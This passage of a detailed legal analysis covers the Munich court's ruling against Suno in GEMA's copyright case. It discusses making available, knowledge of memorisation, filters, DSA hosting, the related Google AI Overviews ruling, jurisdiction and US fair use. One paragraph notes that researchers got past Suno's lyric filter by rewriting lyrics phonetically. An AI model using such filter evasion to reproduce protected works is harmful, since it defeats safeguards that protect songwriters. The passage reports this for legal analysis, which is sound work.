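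Before the ruling, *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a 2025 legal analysis, argued that offering AI outputs through public interfaces may trigger the right of communication to the public.

### Why the claim for making available failed

The court dismissed GEMA's main claim, that Suno had made the songs available, because GEMA had not proved that users could reach them with every prompt.

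A song that may need 176 prompts is not accessible at a time of the user's choice. Suno's free tier allows ten tracks a day, which takes five prompts, so a free user would need 36 days to repeat GEMA's test for "Atemlos".

The reasoning is less persuasive for "Mambo No. 5", since a free user could enter GEMA's four prompts in a few minutes. The judges still treated all six songs alike, because GEMA had filed only one output for each. It had filed further outputs that it considered infringing, but these were versions of other songs. If GEMA had filed several matches for "Mambo No. 5", it might well have won on that song. In the OpenAI case, ChatGPT had returned song lyrics far more reliably, and the same court accepted that OpenAI had made them available.

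### Do the two results fit together?

The same evidence failed to prove making available but proved communication to the public. These findings are consistent in principle, because making available requires that the audience can choose when to access the work, and other forms of communication to the public do not. A radio station, for example, communicates "Forever Young" when it plays the song, even though listeners can't choose when that happens.

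This explains the ruling on the six outputs well. Suno's system transmitted each track to a user in another place, so it does not matter that the user could not predict when the song would appear.

It explains the ruling on the generator less well. A radio station that has "Forever Young" in its archive does not communicate the song until it broadcasts it. The Munich judges relied on Article 8 of the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty, and on cases about works that people can retrieve whenever they like, to show that merely offering the generator was enough. But Article 8 also describes online access as access at a time each member of the public chooses, and the judges had just decided that GEMA had not proved such access.

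One could defend the result by arguing that Suno offers a real chance of hearing the song, which is a form of access if the public is large enough. The general right might then cover unreliable access, while the right of making available would require reliable access. This position is coherent, but the judges did not explain why the cases on reliable access should apply to unreliable access. The position would also need a threshold for how likely the song must be to appear.

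A higher court could avoid the difficulty by ruling that Suno communicates the songs to the public only through the tracks that users receive. Suno would still infringe copyright whenever it delivered a recognisable version of one of the songs, and it would still be liable for the copy in its model, but it would no longer infringe the right of communication to the public just by offering the generator.

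### What Suno knew

Suno said it had not known that its model had memorised anything. German law allows an injunction against a direct infringer who did not know of the infringement, but damages require at least negligence. Suno's knowledge would also matter in deciding whether it had communicated works to the public, if a court regarded its role as indirect.

The judges held that Suno had acted with full knowledge of the consequences. Experts had known about memorisation since at least a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, and Suno was among the companies that should follow such research. The judges also mentioned the tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, and a February 2025 Reddit post by a user who was surprised that the application had rejected original lyrics.

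Suno had bypassed YouTube's download barrier, which the judges treated as further evidence of intent. The bypass shows that Suno deliberately took recordings it was not supposed to download, but it is weak evidence that Suno knew its model would reproduce them.

The finding of negligence is easy to accept. German courts expect anyone who uses copyrighted works to check carefully whether they have permission, and Suno had used millions of recordings despite a known risk of memorisation. The judges also wrote that Suno was aware of memorisation in its own models, but their evidence shows only that it should have known of the risk, which is enough for negligence.

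This difference could matter for the fallback argument. In its 2021 judgment *YouTube and Cyando*, the CJEU held that a platform does not communicate its users' illegal uploads to the public merely because it knows in general that such uploads exist. But it can be liable if it has this general knowledge and fails to take appropriate technical measures. If a higher court considered Suno's role indirect, it would therefore have to look much more closely at Suno's safeguards.

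### Filters, terms of use and takedowns

Besides its lyric filter, Suno cited its restrictions on artists' names, audio uploads, and the spoken tags that producers put on their tracks. GEMA answered that none of these measures existed when it sued.

The Reddit post fits GEMA's account fairly well, because a user would hardly be surprised by an error message in February 2025 if the filter had long been working. But the post does not prove when Suno introduced the filter. Either way, no filter stopped GEMA from entering the lyrics of all six songs.

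The judges regarded Suno as the direct infringer, so they did not need to decide how good the filters were. Responsibility does not pass to the user when a filter fails.

An effective filter could still help Suno in future cases. If users could no longer reach a song, it would be hard to argue that Suno communicates it to the public. And if a user rewrote the lyrics phonetically to get past the filter, as Roh and colleagues did, Suno could argue more plausibly that the user had provoked the output. But the sound-alike words contain no melody, so a court that follows the Munich reasoning might not accept that argument.

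The terms of service are a weaker defence because they are a contract between Suno and its users, and the songwriters never agreed to them. Suno may be able to block a user who breaks the terms, but it cannot use them to reduce the rights of a songwriter such as Kristina Bach.

Suno also has a takedown procedure that lets rightholders report infringing tracks. This makes sense for tracks that users publish, but a private track is accessible only through its direct web address, so the songwriter will normally never learn that it exists. A takedown also comes too late to prevent the copy, because the system has already generated and delivered the track.

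### The exception for temporary copies

Suno argued that any copies of the outputs in Germany were too brief to matter. It said that the edge servers delete a track after a few minutes, and that the copy in the working memory of the user's device only allows her to listen.

Section 44a of the Copyright Act permits temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process. A browser, for example, has to copy a web page into memory to display it. Such copies must also have no independent economic significance, and their only purpose must be to let an intermediary transmit the work in a network or to enable a lawful use of the work.

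The judges did not decide whether the copies were temporary, which GEMA disputed, because the exception failed for other reasons. They found that the copies on the edge servers have economic value of their own, since they let users listen to a track while the system is still generating it. Suno had said that users expect such speed, and the judges inferred that the feature helps Suno keep its customers and increase its profits.

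This reasoning is too broad, because almost every temporary copy on the internet makes something faster or more convenient. If that gave a copy independent economic significance, the exception would cover very little. In *Infopaq II*, a 2012 case about scanning newspaper articles, the CJEU accepted that temporary copies can make a lawful use more efficient. It asked whether the copies bring a profit beyond that from the lawful use itself.

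The court's other reason for rejecting the exception for temporary copies is stronger. Suno was not an intermediary passing someone else's data through a network, because its own system had created the track. The use was also unlawful, because delivering the track infringed the right of communication to the public. Whether the exception applies therefore depends on who is responsible for the output. If a higher court decided that Suno did not communicate the songs to the public, it would have to examine the temporary copies again.

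### Why Suno is not a host

Suno's last defence was Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Under this article, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. This rule protects a video platform, for instance, when a user uploads a pirated film.

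The judges left open whether Article 6 can block an injunction. They held that the article protects only the storage of information that users provide, and that the outputs were Suno's own information. According to the CJEU, a host must also play a neutral, technical and passive role to qualify for this protection. Suno's role was active, because its model had created the tracks.

Suno also relied on Article 6(3), under which an online marketplace can lose its protection from liability under consumer law if customers reasonably believe that it is selling a product itself. Suno argued that because this rule covers only marketplaces, other hosts cannot become liable by adopting content as their own. The judges rejected this reading, but the argument would not have helped much anyway, because adoption matters only if someone else provided the content, and no user had provided the music.

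Suno could have a better claim to protection for its social network, where users decide which tracks to publish. Even there, Suno differs from an ordinary host because its generator produced many of the tracks it stores.

### Google's AI Overviews

Another chamber of the same court had reached a similar conclusion about Google on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26). Two Munich publishers complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, falsely linked them to scams and subscription traps. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies that were in fact dubious.

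A user could get such a summary by searching for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One summary began by confirming the suspicion and ended with advice for victims. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

Google argued that it was only showing other people's information and that users could check the links. In the published ruling, LG München I (2026), the judges held that the summaries were Google's own statements because the AI had worded and organised them independently and only Google could influence its algorithms. They rejected the hosting protection and held that a false statement does not become harmless just because a reader could check it. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

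Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual. The Suno judges cited the Google ruling only on whether the DSA affects injunctions, but both chambers held that a company is responsible for what its AI generates when the company, rather than the user, determines the content.

However, Google was liable partly because its AI had added claims that none of the linked sources contained, whereas Suno was liable because its model had retained too much of its sources. The Google case was also about a company's reputation, not copyright, so it does not show who makes a copy or what counts as a public under copyright law.

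The CJEU could say more about copying and communication in *Like Company v Google*, where two of the Hungarian court's questions concern a chatbot's answers. According to the CJEU's press release, Advocate General Szpunar thinks such answers can infringe press publishers' rights in certain circumstances. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) gives the examples of answers that let people skip an article and of copying from behind a paywall.

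Gemini retrieves articles from the web while it answers, whereas GEMA's case depended on what Suno's model had retained from training. But Szpunar also separately considers in his Opinion whether the chatbot's provider carries out the acts of use. If the CJEU decides that question, German courts will have to take its answer into account when a company blames its users for an output.

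## How could a German court rule on training in the United States?

The Munich court could rule on Suno's training in the United States because German law gives collecting societies a privilege. A society that can sue a company in one German court may bring all its claims against that company there. The judges held that this rule covers claims about infringements abroad, and they decided those claims under US copyright law.

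The court followed standard practice in applying US law, but its jurisdiction is more doubtful because it rests on a rule that German legislators wrote with travelling concert organisers in mind.

### Jurisdiction, applicable law and enforcement

A cross-border case raises three separate questions: whether a court may hear it, which country's law the court applies and where the winner can enforce the judgment. If two Germans crash into each other while driving in Spain, a German court may hear the dispute but still have to apply Spanish traffic rules. If the loser keeps his money in Spain, the winner may need help from the Spanish authorities to collect it.

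In the Suno case, the answers depend on where Suno acted:

| | Acts in Germany | Training in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Could the Munich court hear the claim? | Yes, because GEMA alleged infringements in Munich | Yes, because GEMA could add it to its German claims |
| Whose copyright law applied? | German law | US law |
| Who can enforce the order? | German authorities | German authorities within Germany, but only US authorities in the US |

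### A rule for travelling concert organisers

No international agreement settles which country's courts may hear a dispute between GEMA and Suno. Law professor Marketa Trimble explains in *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* (2026) that the EU's regulation on jurisdiction does not settle this either, because Suno is not domiciled in the EU. The court therefore had to use German rules on jurisdiction.

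Those rules mostly deal with local jurisdiction, such as whether a claimant should sue in Munich or Hamburg. German courts also use them to decide international jurisdiction, a principle lawyers call dual functionality. If a rule makes Munich the right place to sue, it normally also makes Germany the right country.

The local rule on jurisdiction is section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act, reproduced in GEMA's *Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetz*. A society that sues over a right it administers must go to the court where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. If different courts have jurisdiction over several disputes with the same infringer, the society may bring all its claims before one of those courts.

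Jurisdiction over the claims about Germany was straightforward, and Suno did not contest it. GEMA alleged that Suno offered its generator throughout the country, including Munich, and a plausible allegation is enough at this stage. The judges then used the second paragraph to extend jurisdiction to the claims about training in the United States.

The rule goes back to a 1962 bill. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, a Bundestag document, the courts at GEMA's seat used to accept all its lawsuits over unauthorised concerts, wherever the concert had taken place. Organisers from other cities had to travel or pay a lawyer, which often cost far more than GEMA was demanding. Many did not appear and lost by default. The bill ended this by requiring GEMA to sue where the infringement took place.

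The second paragraph made an exception for organisers who moved from place to place. Without it, GEMA would have needed five lawsuits against an organiser who played its songs without permission in five towns. The drafters thought this would make it too hard for GEMA to enforce its rights.

The rule was mainly meant to protect defendants from having to fight GEMA far from home, but GEMA has used the exception to make a Massachusetts company defend its American conduct in Munich. The judges pointed out that the legislators had worded the exception in general terms, and that the Federal Court of Justice had refused in 1969 to limit it to travelling organisers. Those are good arguments against reading the example narrowly, but the memorandum discusses lawsuits within Germany, and nothing in its explanation of the rule suggests that the drafters were thinking of infringements abroad.

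### Suno's objections

Suno argued that section 131 cannot give German courts jurisdiction over a purely foreign act, because it lets a collecting society choose between German courts only once another rule has given them jurisdiction. Munich Regional Court I replied that the section's second paragraph, like other rules on local jurisdiction, also determines whether German courts can hear the case at all, and that its wording does not require every infringement to have taken place in Germany.

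The wording is less helpful to GEMA than that reply suggests. The second paragraph applies when "different courts" have jurisdiction under the first. No German court had jurisdiction over the training under the first paragraph, because Suno neither trained its model in Germany nor has its seat there. The second paragraph therefore covers the training only if an American court counts as one of the different courts, although a German statute cannot give an American court jurisdiction. One can defend that reading as a consequence of dual functionality, which treats foreign places as if they were German court districts, but it goes further than inferring that a court in Munich may hear a case about an infringement in Munich.

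The judges wrote that no German court would have jurisdiction if none of the infringements had taken place in Germany. German courts therefore could not hear a case against a developer that trained on the six songs in the United States and never offered its product in Germany. But the court's reading of section 131 does not stop a society with a plausible German claim from adding claims about copying in Japan or Brazil.

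Suno also objected that courts must interpret narrowly any exception to the rule that a defendant is sued in its home court. The judges answered that the decisions Suno cited did not establish this principle and only prevent a court with jurisdiction over torts (civil wrongs such as copyright infringement) from also hearing other kinds of claim. This is not quite right about *Kalfelis*, a 1988 judgment in which the CJEU did say that such exceptions should be read narrowly. However, the CJEU was interpreting a European convention that does not govern lawsuits against American companies, so *Kalfelis* could not settle the point in Suno's favor.

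Suno argued that, under the principle of territoriality, Germany may not regulate what happens in another country. The judges distinguished three powers of a state under international law: making rules, deciding cases and enforcing decisions. Only enforcement is strictly limited to a state's own territory, so German officials cannot seize Suno's computers in Massachusetts. To use the other two powers, a state needs a genuine link to the case. Territoriality in copyright is a different principle, which determines which country's law applies.

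This distinction is sound, but the judges chose an odd link to Germany. They relied on the protective principle, which allows a state to act against threats to its important interests. States normally invoke it for matters such as espionage or counterfeit currency, and making lawsuits easier for a collecting society is not a comparable interest. The training's effects in Germany, where Suno offered the resulting model, would have been a more natural link.

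German courts require a sufficient domestic connection when a claimant relies on section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows lawsuits against foreign defendants who have property in Germany. The judges said that even if section 131 also required such a connection, this case had one, because GEMA is based in Germany, it represents mainly German rightholders, and the alleged infringements in the two countries are closely related.

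The last reason is the strongest. Both sets of claims concern the same songs and models, and the copy on the German servers exists because of the training in the United States. The other two reasons only show that the claimants are German, which is true in almost any lawsuit GEMA brings.

GEMA had invoked section 23 as an alternative. Suno replied that section 131 provides for "exclusive" jurisdiction and therefore rules out section 23. The court did not need to decide this, because it had accepted jurisdiction under section 131.

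### Is the jurisdiction exorbitant?

Tobias Lutzi, a scholar of private international law, which deals with cross-border disputes, discussed these problems the day after the hearing in *Muscles from Munich* (Lutzi, 2026). He thought nothing in the wording of section 131 excluded an international reading, but warned that this reading would create a "clearly exorbitant forum actoris", an excessive right for claimants to sue at home.

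Lutzi called the forum exorbitant but suggested that it "might be justified" by the special nature of collecting societies. German law regulates these societies heavily and requires them, for example, to grant licences on appropriate terms. The judges cited his post for this justification but were less cautious than he was, concluding that their reading did not give German courts excessive jurisdiction.

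The justification is only partly convincing. The duty to grant licences protects music users from a society's monopoly, so GEMA cannot simply refuse to deal with an AI company, but this does not explain why that company should have to defend its American conduct in Germany. A better argument is that a society represents many authors who could never afford to sue in every country where somebody copies their songs.

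Lutzi also asked whether the training could fall under the second paragraph, since it might have only one place of infringement. He thought that other infringements by the same company, such as streaming infringing outputs in Germany, should count. The court took essentially this view. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the resulting test allows the infringing acts to differ as long as the infringer is the same.

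On Suno's use of the word "exclusive", he noted that other scholars do not automatically extend exclusive local jurisdiction to the international level. If it did extend that far, German courts might be unable to recognise foreign judgments in such disputes. This supports GEMA's argument that it could also rely on section 23, at least if Suno has property in Germany.

Trimble called the court's jurisdiction the main surprise of the ruling. One would normally expect a German court to hear only claims about infringements in Germany when the defendant is based elsewhere. She attributed the exception to Germany's "pro-author copyright policy" and compared it to a French rule that lets composers of film music enforce certain rights in French courts.

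Her explanation fits the court's use of section 131 better than it fits the section's history. She writes that a collecting society may sue where it has its own seat, but the statute refers to the infringer's seat. The 1962 bill was meant to end lawsuits at GEMA's seat.

*Throwing comity to the wind* (2026), published on the American blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World on the day of the ruling, was much sharper. It called this part of the decision "stunning" and accused the court of ignoring comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' legal systems. It also cited the EU's own arguments in *Abitron v Hetronic*, an American trade mark case.

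The comparison with *Abitron* is limited because that case was about how far American trade mark law reaches sales abroad, whereas the Munich judges applied American law to American conduct. Courts have also heard foreign copyright claims before. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth*, a 2011 case about *Star Wars* helmets, the UK Supreme Court let a claim under US copyright law go ahead. But the defendant in that case lived in England. Comity is a stronger objection when a court rules on what a foreign company did in the company's home country, especially if the courts there are still working out the law.

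American companies are also more exposed to section 131 than European ones. If a French company trained a model in France, the EU regulation would apply instead of the German rule. A German court could then normally rule only on the harm in Germany, unless the company had its seat there.

### Why US law applied

Copyright is territorial, meaning each country's law protects a song only within that country. Suno's copying in the United States could therefore infringe the US Copyright Act but not the German one.

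Under Article 8 of the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts apply the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. GEMA sought protection in Germany for the stored model and the outputs, and in the United States for the training. Suno could therefore defend itself against the training claim by relying on fair use, a defence that German law does not have.

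Other parts of the dispute stayed under German law. The judges used German procedural rules to establish the facts, including whether the model had memorised the songs. German law also governed GEMA's contracts with the songwriters, because GEMA manages the rights and has its seat in Germany, which was the decisive factor under the Rome I Regulation on contracts.

A German judge has to establish the content of foreign law, including how foreign courts apply it. Lutzi had thought the court might order expert evidence on this. Suno asked for an expert, but the judges preferred to do their own research. They used the decisions both sides had filed and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. Trimble writes that 31 of the judgment's 137 pages deal with US law and that the judges understood it well.

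### Why an author or a label could not do the same

Section 131 covers only claims by collecting societies. Kristina Bach, who wrote "Atemlos", could sue Suno in Germany over what it does in Germany, but she could not use this section to add a claim about the training in the United States. Reed Smith notes that music publishers and record labels cannot use it either.

They might still try section 23 if Suno has property in Germany and the case has a sufficient connection to the country. It is unclear from the Munich ruling whether that would work. Otherwise, they would normally have to sue in the United States over the training.

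An author can benefit from section 131 indirectly by letting a collecting society sue. The judges did not think this would make the section available to everyone, because a society may bring somebody else's claim in its own name only if it has a legitimate interest. Preiss (2026), in *Suno’s German court defeat tests Europe’s reach over US AI training*, asks whether collecting societies will become copyright enforcers in the AI market. Section 131 gives them an advantage in that role, at least in Germany.

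### How GEMA showed that it held the AI rights

GEMA could sue only over rights it administers, so it relied on the supplementary agreements. These covered training and outputs and allowed it to pursue past infringements. That permission mattered because only the agreement for "Atemlos" was complete when GEMA filed its claim in January 2025. The last signature for "Mambo No. 5" is dated 20 October 2025, the day before GEMA extended the claim to the American training.

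German courts can strike down unfair standard terms, but they do not normally review whether the main bargain is fair. The judges treated the transfer of the AI rights as the main bargain, so they checked only whether the terms were clear and whether they would surprise the people who signed. The writers could hardly have been surprised, because they had signed specifically so that GEMA could bring this case.

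The court did not decide whether GEMA's ordinary contracts already cover AI. One version of the supplementary agreement stated that the parties assumed these contracts did, while others referred only to legal uncertainty. If the ordinary contracts are not enough, GEMA will need new signatures before it can sue over other songs. Collecting signatures for six hits is manageable, but doing so for its whole repertoire would take a lot of work.

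The signature for "Daddy Cool" was the most complicated. Frank Farian, the producer behind Boney M., had died, and his daughter and a long-time adviser signed under a power of attorney from 2022. The document applied if Farian could not manage his affairs because of illness or for other reasons. The judges read this broadly enough to include death, and another clause kept the power valid after he died. The adviser also testified that Farian had wanted the two of them to look after his music if he died.

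The same adviser testified that Farian alone had composed the music, although the adviser had been a child when the song appeared and had met Farian only in 1990. GEMA's catalogue also listed Farian as the only composer. This evidence is not especially strong, but Suno offered no facts to contradict it.

Suno said only that GEMA had likely transferred its rights to the Harry Fox Agency in the United States and International Copyright Enterprise, a joint licensing body in Europe. The judges found that these organisations grant licences on behalf of GEMA or other societies and do not own the rights.

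The two Alphaville songs raised a different problem, because their third co-writer had not signed. The other two, Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd, could still seek an injunction, so the judges interpreted their agreements as at least authorising GEMA to seek one for them. To be safe, GEMA had both men sign an express authorisation, completed a week before the March 2026 hearing.

This works well for the German claims but less well for the American one. The judges cited a 2025 Californian decision, *Tempo Music v Miley Cyrus*, to show that co-authors can sue separately under US law and transfer that right. But Tempo had acquired a co-writer's share of a song's copyright, whereas the Munich judges had found that Gold and Lloyd could not give GEMA an exclusive right. In *Silvers v Sony Pictures* (2005), the federal appeals court covering California held that a mere right to sue is not enough.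 Suno therefore has a fairly good argument that GEMA could not sue over the American training on "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", even if it could for the other four pieces.

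## Why was the training not fair use under US law?

The Munich court accepted that training a model on copyrighted music can be fair use. It rejected Suno's fair use defence because the model had memorised the six songs and generated recognisable versions of them, giving users much the same music to listen to.

An American court could reach the same result, especially for a song as easy to obtain as "Mambo No. 5". But the Munich reasoning has two weak points. The judges had very little evidence that Suno had cost the songwriters any income. They also judged the copies Suno made in 2023 and 2024 mainly by tracks that GEMA's staff and lawyers generated later.

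### The four factors

US copyright law applied because Suno had made the training copies in the United States. That law has no separate exception for text and data mining, so AI companies rely on fair use, a flexible defence that Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. A reviewer who quotes a few lines of a novel is a classic example. Courts consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
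2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value

Courts weigh the factors together in light of the purpose of copyright, which is to encourage new works. No single factor decides the case. The party that invokes fair use has to prove it.

Before considering fair use, Munich Regional Court I had to find that Suno had copied the songs. Suno had downloaded the recordings, converted them into other formats and made backups. Each step created a copy under US law, even if nobody ever listens to it. The judges did not decide whether the model's parameters are also a copy under US law, because GEMA had made that claim only for Germany. The US part of the ruling therefore doesn't depend on the disputed theory that a model can be a copy, although it does depend on the finding that the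 model had memorised the songs.

### Bartz and Kadrey

Suno relied mainly on two rulings from June 2025 by federal judges in San Francisco, both about books and language models.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, authors sued the company behind the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup found the training spectacularly transformative, meaning it used the books for a very different purpose from reading them, and held that it was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but held that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. The parties settled, and a court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), it covers roughly 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, or around $1.45 billion in total.

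Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria reluctantly ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v Meta*. He thought training on protected works without permission would often be unlawful, because AI could flood the market and leave people with less reason to create. But the authors had given him no real evidence of this harm. Their expert also could not get Meta's model to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of their books, even with prompts designed to expose training data.

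| | Bartz v Anthropic | Kadrey v Meta | GEMA v Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Books | Books | Six compositions |
| Source of the copies | Bought books and pirate sites | Various, including a pirate library | YouTube, past a download barrier |
| What the model returned to users | No infringing text alleged | At most about 50 words | Recognisable versions of the songs |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence presented | No |

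The Munich judges distinguished both cases by the models' outputs. They relied on Alsup's remark that if the outputs had been infringing, "Authors would have a different case", and concluded that he would then have judged the training differently.

Alsup may instead have meant a separate lawsuit about the outputs, since he then said that the authors could bring such a case if infringing outputs ever appeared. He had also assumed for the purposes of his ruling that Anthropic's models had memorised the books, and he still found the training fair, partly because filters kept the copied text from users. Under *Bartz*, memorisation alone therefore does not defeat fair use. Suno has filters too, but they did not stop GEMA from getting copied material out of the system.

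Suno called these the only two American decisions on the question. That was accurate for generative AI, but in February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware had rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v Ross*. Ross, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on editorial summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' competing service. Ross's product did not generate text, and the company appealed, but the ruling still shows that American judges do not treat all AI training as fair use.

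### A new purpose, or the same songs again?

Suno said that it had copied the songs to learn about style and structure and to build a tool for making new music, not to let people hear the originals. It argued that any infringing tracks were too rare to change the purpose of the training.

The judges applied the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Andy Warhol Foundation v Goldsmith*. Warhol had based a picture of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the picture to a magazine for an issue about Prince. The Supreme Court held that this use served much the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, and that a new style was not enough to justify it. Courts must therefore ask whether the specific use has a sufficiently different purpose, especially if it is commercial.

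The Munich judges found that Suno's use had no new purpose, because people can listen to its version of "Forever Young" in the same way as the original. Suno's intentions did not matter because the test is objective. The judges contrasted this with cases about image search, where thumbnails had a new purpose because they led users to the websites with the originals. Suno's use was also commercial, since it charges for most of its service.

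*Warhol*, however, tells courts to examine the use that allegedly infringes copyright, and GEMA's American claim was about the training copies, not the outputs. Suno objected that GEMA's staff had requested the outputs and so, in effect, authorised them. The judges replied that the outputs were only evidence of the earlier copying. If so, it is hard to see why the outputs' purpose should count as the purpose of the training.

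The best defence of the court is that Suno copied the songs to make a product, so it seems reasonable to judge the copying by what the product does. But the product mostly makes new songs, a use the judges accepted could be transformative. The court considered almost only the infringing outputs, and a more careful analysis would have weighed them against that use.

Another problem with the court's approach is that the legality of a download could depend on whether the finished model, months later, has memorised the song. Nobody could know that when Suno downloaded "Rasputin". An American judge might prefer to treat the training as one use and each infringing output as another.

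The judges added that Suno had not explained why it needed these six songs. No developer could pass that test, because removing one song from a set of millions makes no noticeable difference. The same objection would have worked against any single book in *Kadrey*. But Chhabria accepted there that Meta reasonably needed to copy whole books, because models learn better from good writing.

*Kadrey* contains a better argument for GEMA in a footnote, where Chhabria contrasted Meta's general-purpose model with one designed to create works that are similar to its training data or that compete with them. Suno designed its generator to make songs, which compete with the music it was trained on, although it did not design it to copy old songs. A language model that can also write computer code and business letters competes less directly with novels.

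### Creative works, copied whole

The nature of the works counted against Suno because songs are creative, and copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. Suno pointed out that the songwriters had already published them. The judges replied that publication status matters mainly when a work is unpublished, since copying an unpublished work is hardly ever fair.

Suno also said it had extracted only musical patterns, which copyright does not protect. It compared itself to Google Books, which scanned millions of books to make them searchable. The Munich judges, following Chhabria, answered that Google's search engine did not depend on how well the books were written, whereas a generative model learns from the creative choices in its training data. This is a good answer, but it probably matters little for the overall result, because Alsup and Chhabria both counted the creativity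 of the books against the AI companies and still found fair use.

The amount copied was clear because Suno had used complete recordings. But copying a whole work can be fair if the copy remains an intermediate step that the public never sees. In *Sega v Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The appeal court allowed this because copying was the only way to reach the software's functional parts, which copyright did not protect.

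The judges held that Suno's copies had not stayed internal in this way, because its generator reproduced the songs in its output. They also used the Google Books case to show where the limit of fair use might lie. Google displayed only short snippets and permanently blocked parts of every book, so even a patient user could not assemble a substitute for the original. Suno's generator, in contrast, could output an entire song.

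Suno had a fairly good reason for using whole recordings, since a model cannot learn how a song develops from a ten-second excerpt. The judges dismissed this reason because it applied to music in general and not to these six songs. But no developer could show that its model needed particular songs. The judges' point about the outputs is much stronger and would have been enough to reject fair use.

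### Did Suno harm the market?

Suno said that GEMA had not proved a single lost sale. Nobody had shown that people listened to AI versions of "Daddy Cool" instead of the original.

The judges put the burden of proof on Suno, as Chhabria had done with Meta. GEMA only had to define the market, which it described as music that people play and listen to, including streaming, downloads, radio and television. Suno then had to prove that its use did not substantially harm that market. Suno tried to use a German rule that would have made GEMA disclose its revenue from the songs, but the court held that US law governs the burden of proof and contains no such rule.

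To show that harm was likely, the judges cited 2.2 million visitors in a month and said this was enough even if only one prompt in 176 produced the song. They also cited YouTube tutorials on making covers with Suno and a post by a Suno investor who said she now did most of her listening on Suno. US law supports part of this approach, because courts must ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did.

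Still, the evidence is weak. The investor's post does not show that she listened to copies of existing songs. The number of visitors means little unless we know how many of them entered the lyrics of a famous song. A subscriber on Suno's $10 plan pays two cents per track, so GEMA's test would have cost about $7 for "Atemlos" and 16 cents for "Mambo No. 5". Both songs were free on YouTube, so few people would use Suno as a substitute for listening to "Atemlos".

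The finding is also hard to reconcile with the dismissal of GEMA's claim for making the songs available. The judges wrote that users could freely access the infringing tracks, but they had dismissed that claim because GEMA had not proved that users could reach the songs when they wanted. They quoted a report in which the US Copyright Office said that copies can replace sales if they are "readily accessible by end users". It is doubtful that a song meets that condition if reaching it may take 176 attempts.

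Cover versions are probably the more realistic harm. In the United States, anyone who releases a cover has to pay the songwriters a royalty. Someone who makes a cover with Suno and publishes it without a licence pays them nothing, and one of the tutorials promised to turn famous songs into cash. GEMA could have used such covers to make a stronger argument about market harm.

GEMA did not claim the licence fees that Suno could have paid for training data as another loss. This was wise, since Alsup and Chhabria had both rejected that argument. If every unpaid fee counted as market harm, no unlicensed use could be fair.

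The judges found that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno, and they saw no reason to make an exception for a new technology. They wrote that not all models memorise their training data and that developers can take licences. The court ruled only on a model that had memorised particular songs and returned them to users. GEMA went further in its statement on the ruling, claiming the court had confirmed that US law requires AI providers to obtain licences from GEMA.

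### Does YouTube's cipher control access?

The judges also found that the way Suno had obtained the songs weighed against fair use. Suno had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher to download the recordings, and US copyright law forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work (17 U.S.C. § 1201).

Suno replied that the cipher controls copying, not access, because anyone can play the songs on YouTube. The distinction matters in US law because Section 1201 bans tools for breaking copy protection, but not the act of breaking it. If the cipher only prevents copying, Suno did not violate the section by circumventing it, although the copies could still infringe copyright.

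The Munich court decided that the cipher controls access. It cited three American decisions that reached the same conclusion: *UMG v Kurbanov* (2021), *Yout v RIAA* (2022) and *Cordova v Huneault* (2026). It added that a measure can control both access and copying, and that it need not be impossible to circumvent, as is also the case under German law.

The three decisions are less solid than they look, because none followed a trial. In *Kurbanov* the defendant had stopped defending himself, and the other two judges were only deciding whether a complaint was strong enough to proceed. Suno can also cite *Lexmark v Static Control*, a 2004 appeal ruling about printer cartridges, in which the judges reasoned that a lock on a house's back door does not control access if the front door is open. Suno could compare that open door to YouTube, where anyone can listen to the music.

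The counterargument is that the cipher protects the media file, which ordinary users never reach directly. Both views are reasonable, but the Munich judges did not help their own view by describing the cipher as a measure to prevent downloading, which is how one would normally describe copy protection.

Even if Suno broke section 1201, it is unclear how much this should matter for fair use. The Munich judges relied on *Harper & Row v Nation*, a 1985 case in which a magazine published extracts from a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs. The Supreme Court counted the magazine's conduct against it. Alsup was similarly strict about pirated books. Chhabria disagreed, reasoning that fair use exists to encourage useful new works, not to reward good behaviour.

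The Munich judges took a middle position, holding that unlawful acquisition weighs heavily against fair use but doesn't rule it out. They cited the Supreme Court's more recent ruling in *Google v Oracle* (2021) on other points, but did not address the majority's comment that it was justifiable to doubt whether bad faith has any role in fair use. This omission probably did not change the result, because the judges had already decided, without relying on the cipher, that the purpose of the use counted against Suno.

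### The US test for an injunction

In Germany, a copyright owner who proves infringement and a risk of repetition normally gets an injunction. American courts have more discretion. Under *eBay v MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court ruling on patents that courts also apply to copyright, the claimant must show that:

- it has suffered irreparable harm
- money is not an adequate remedy
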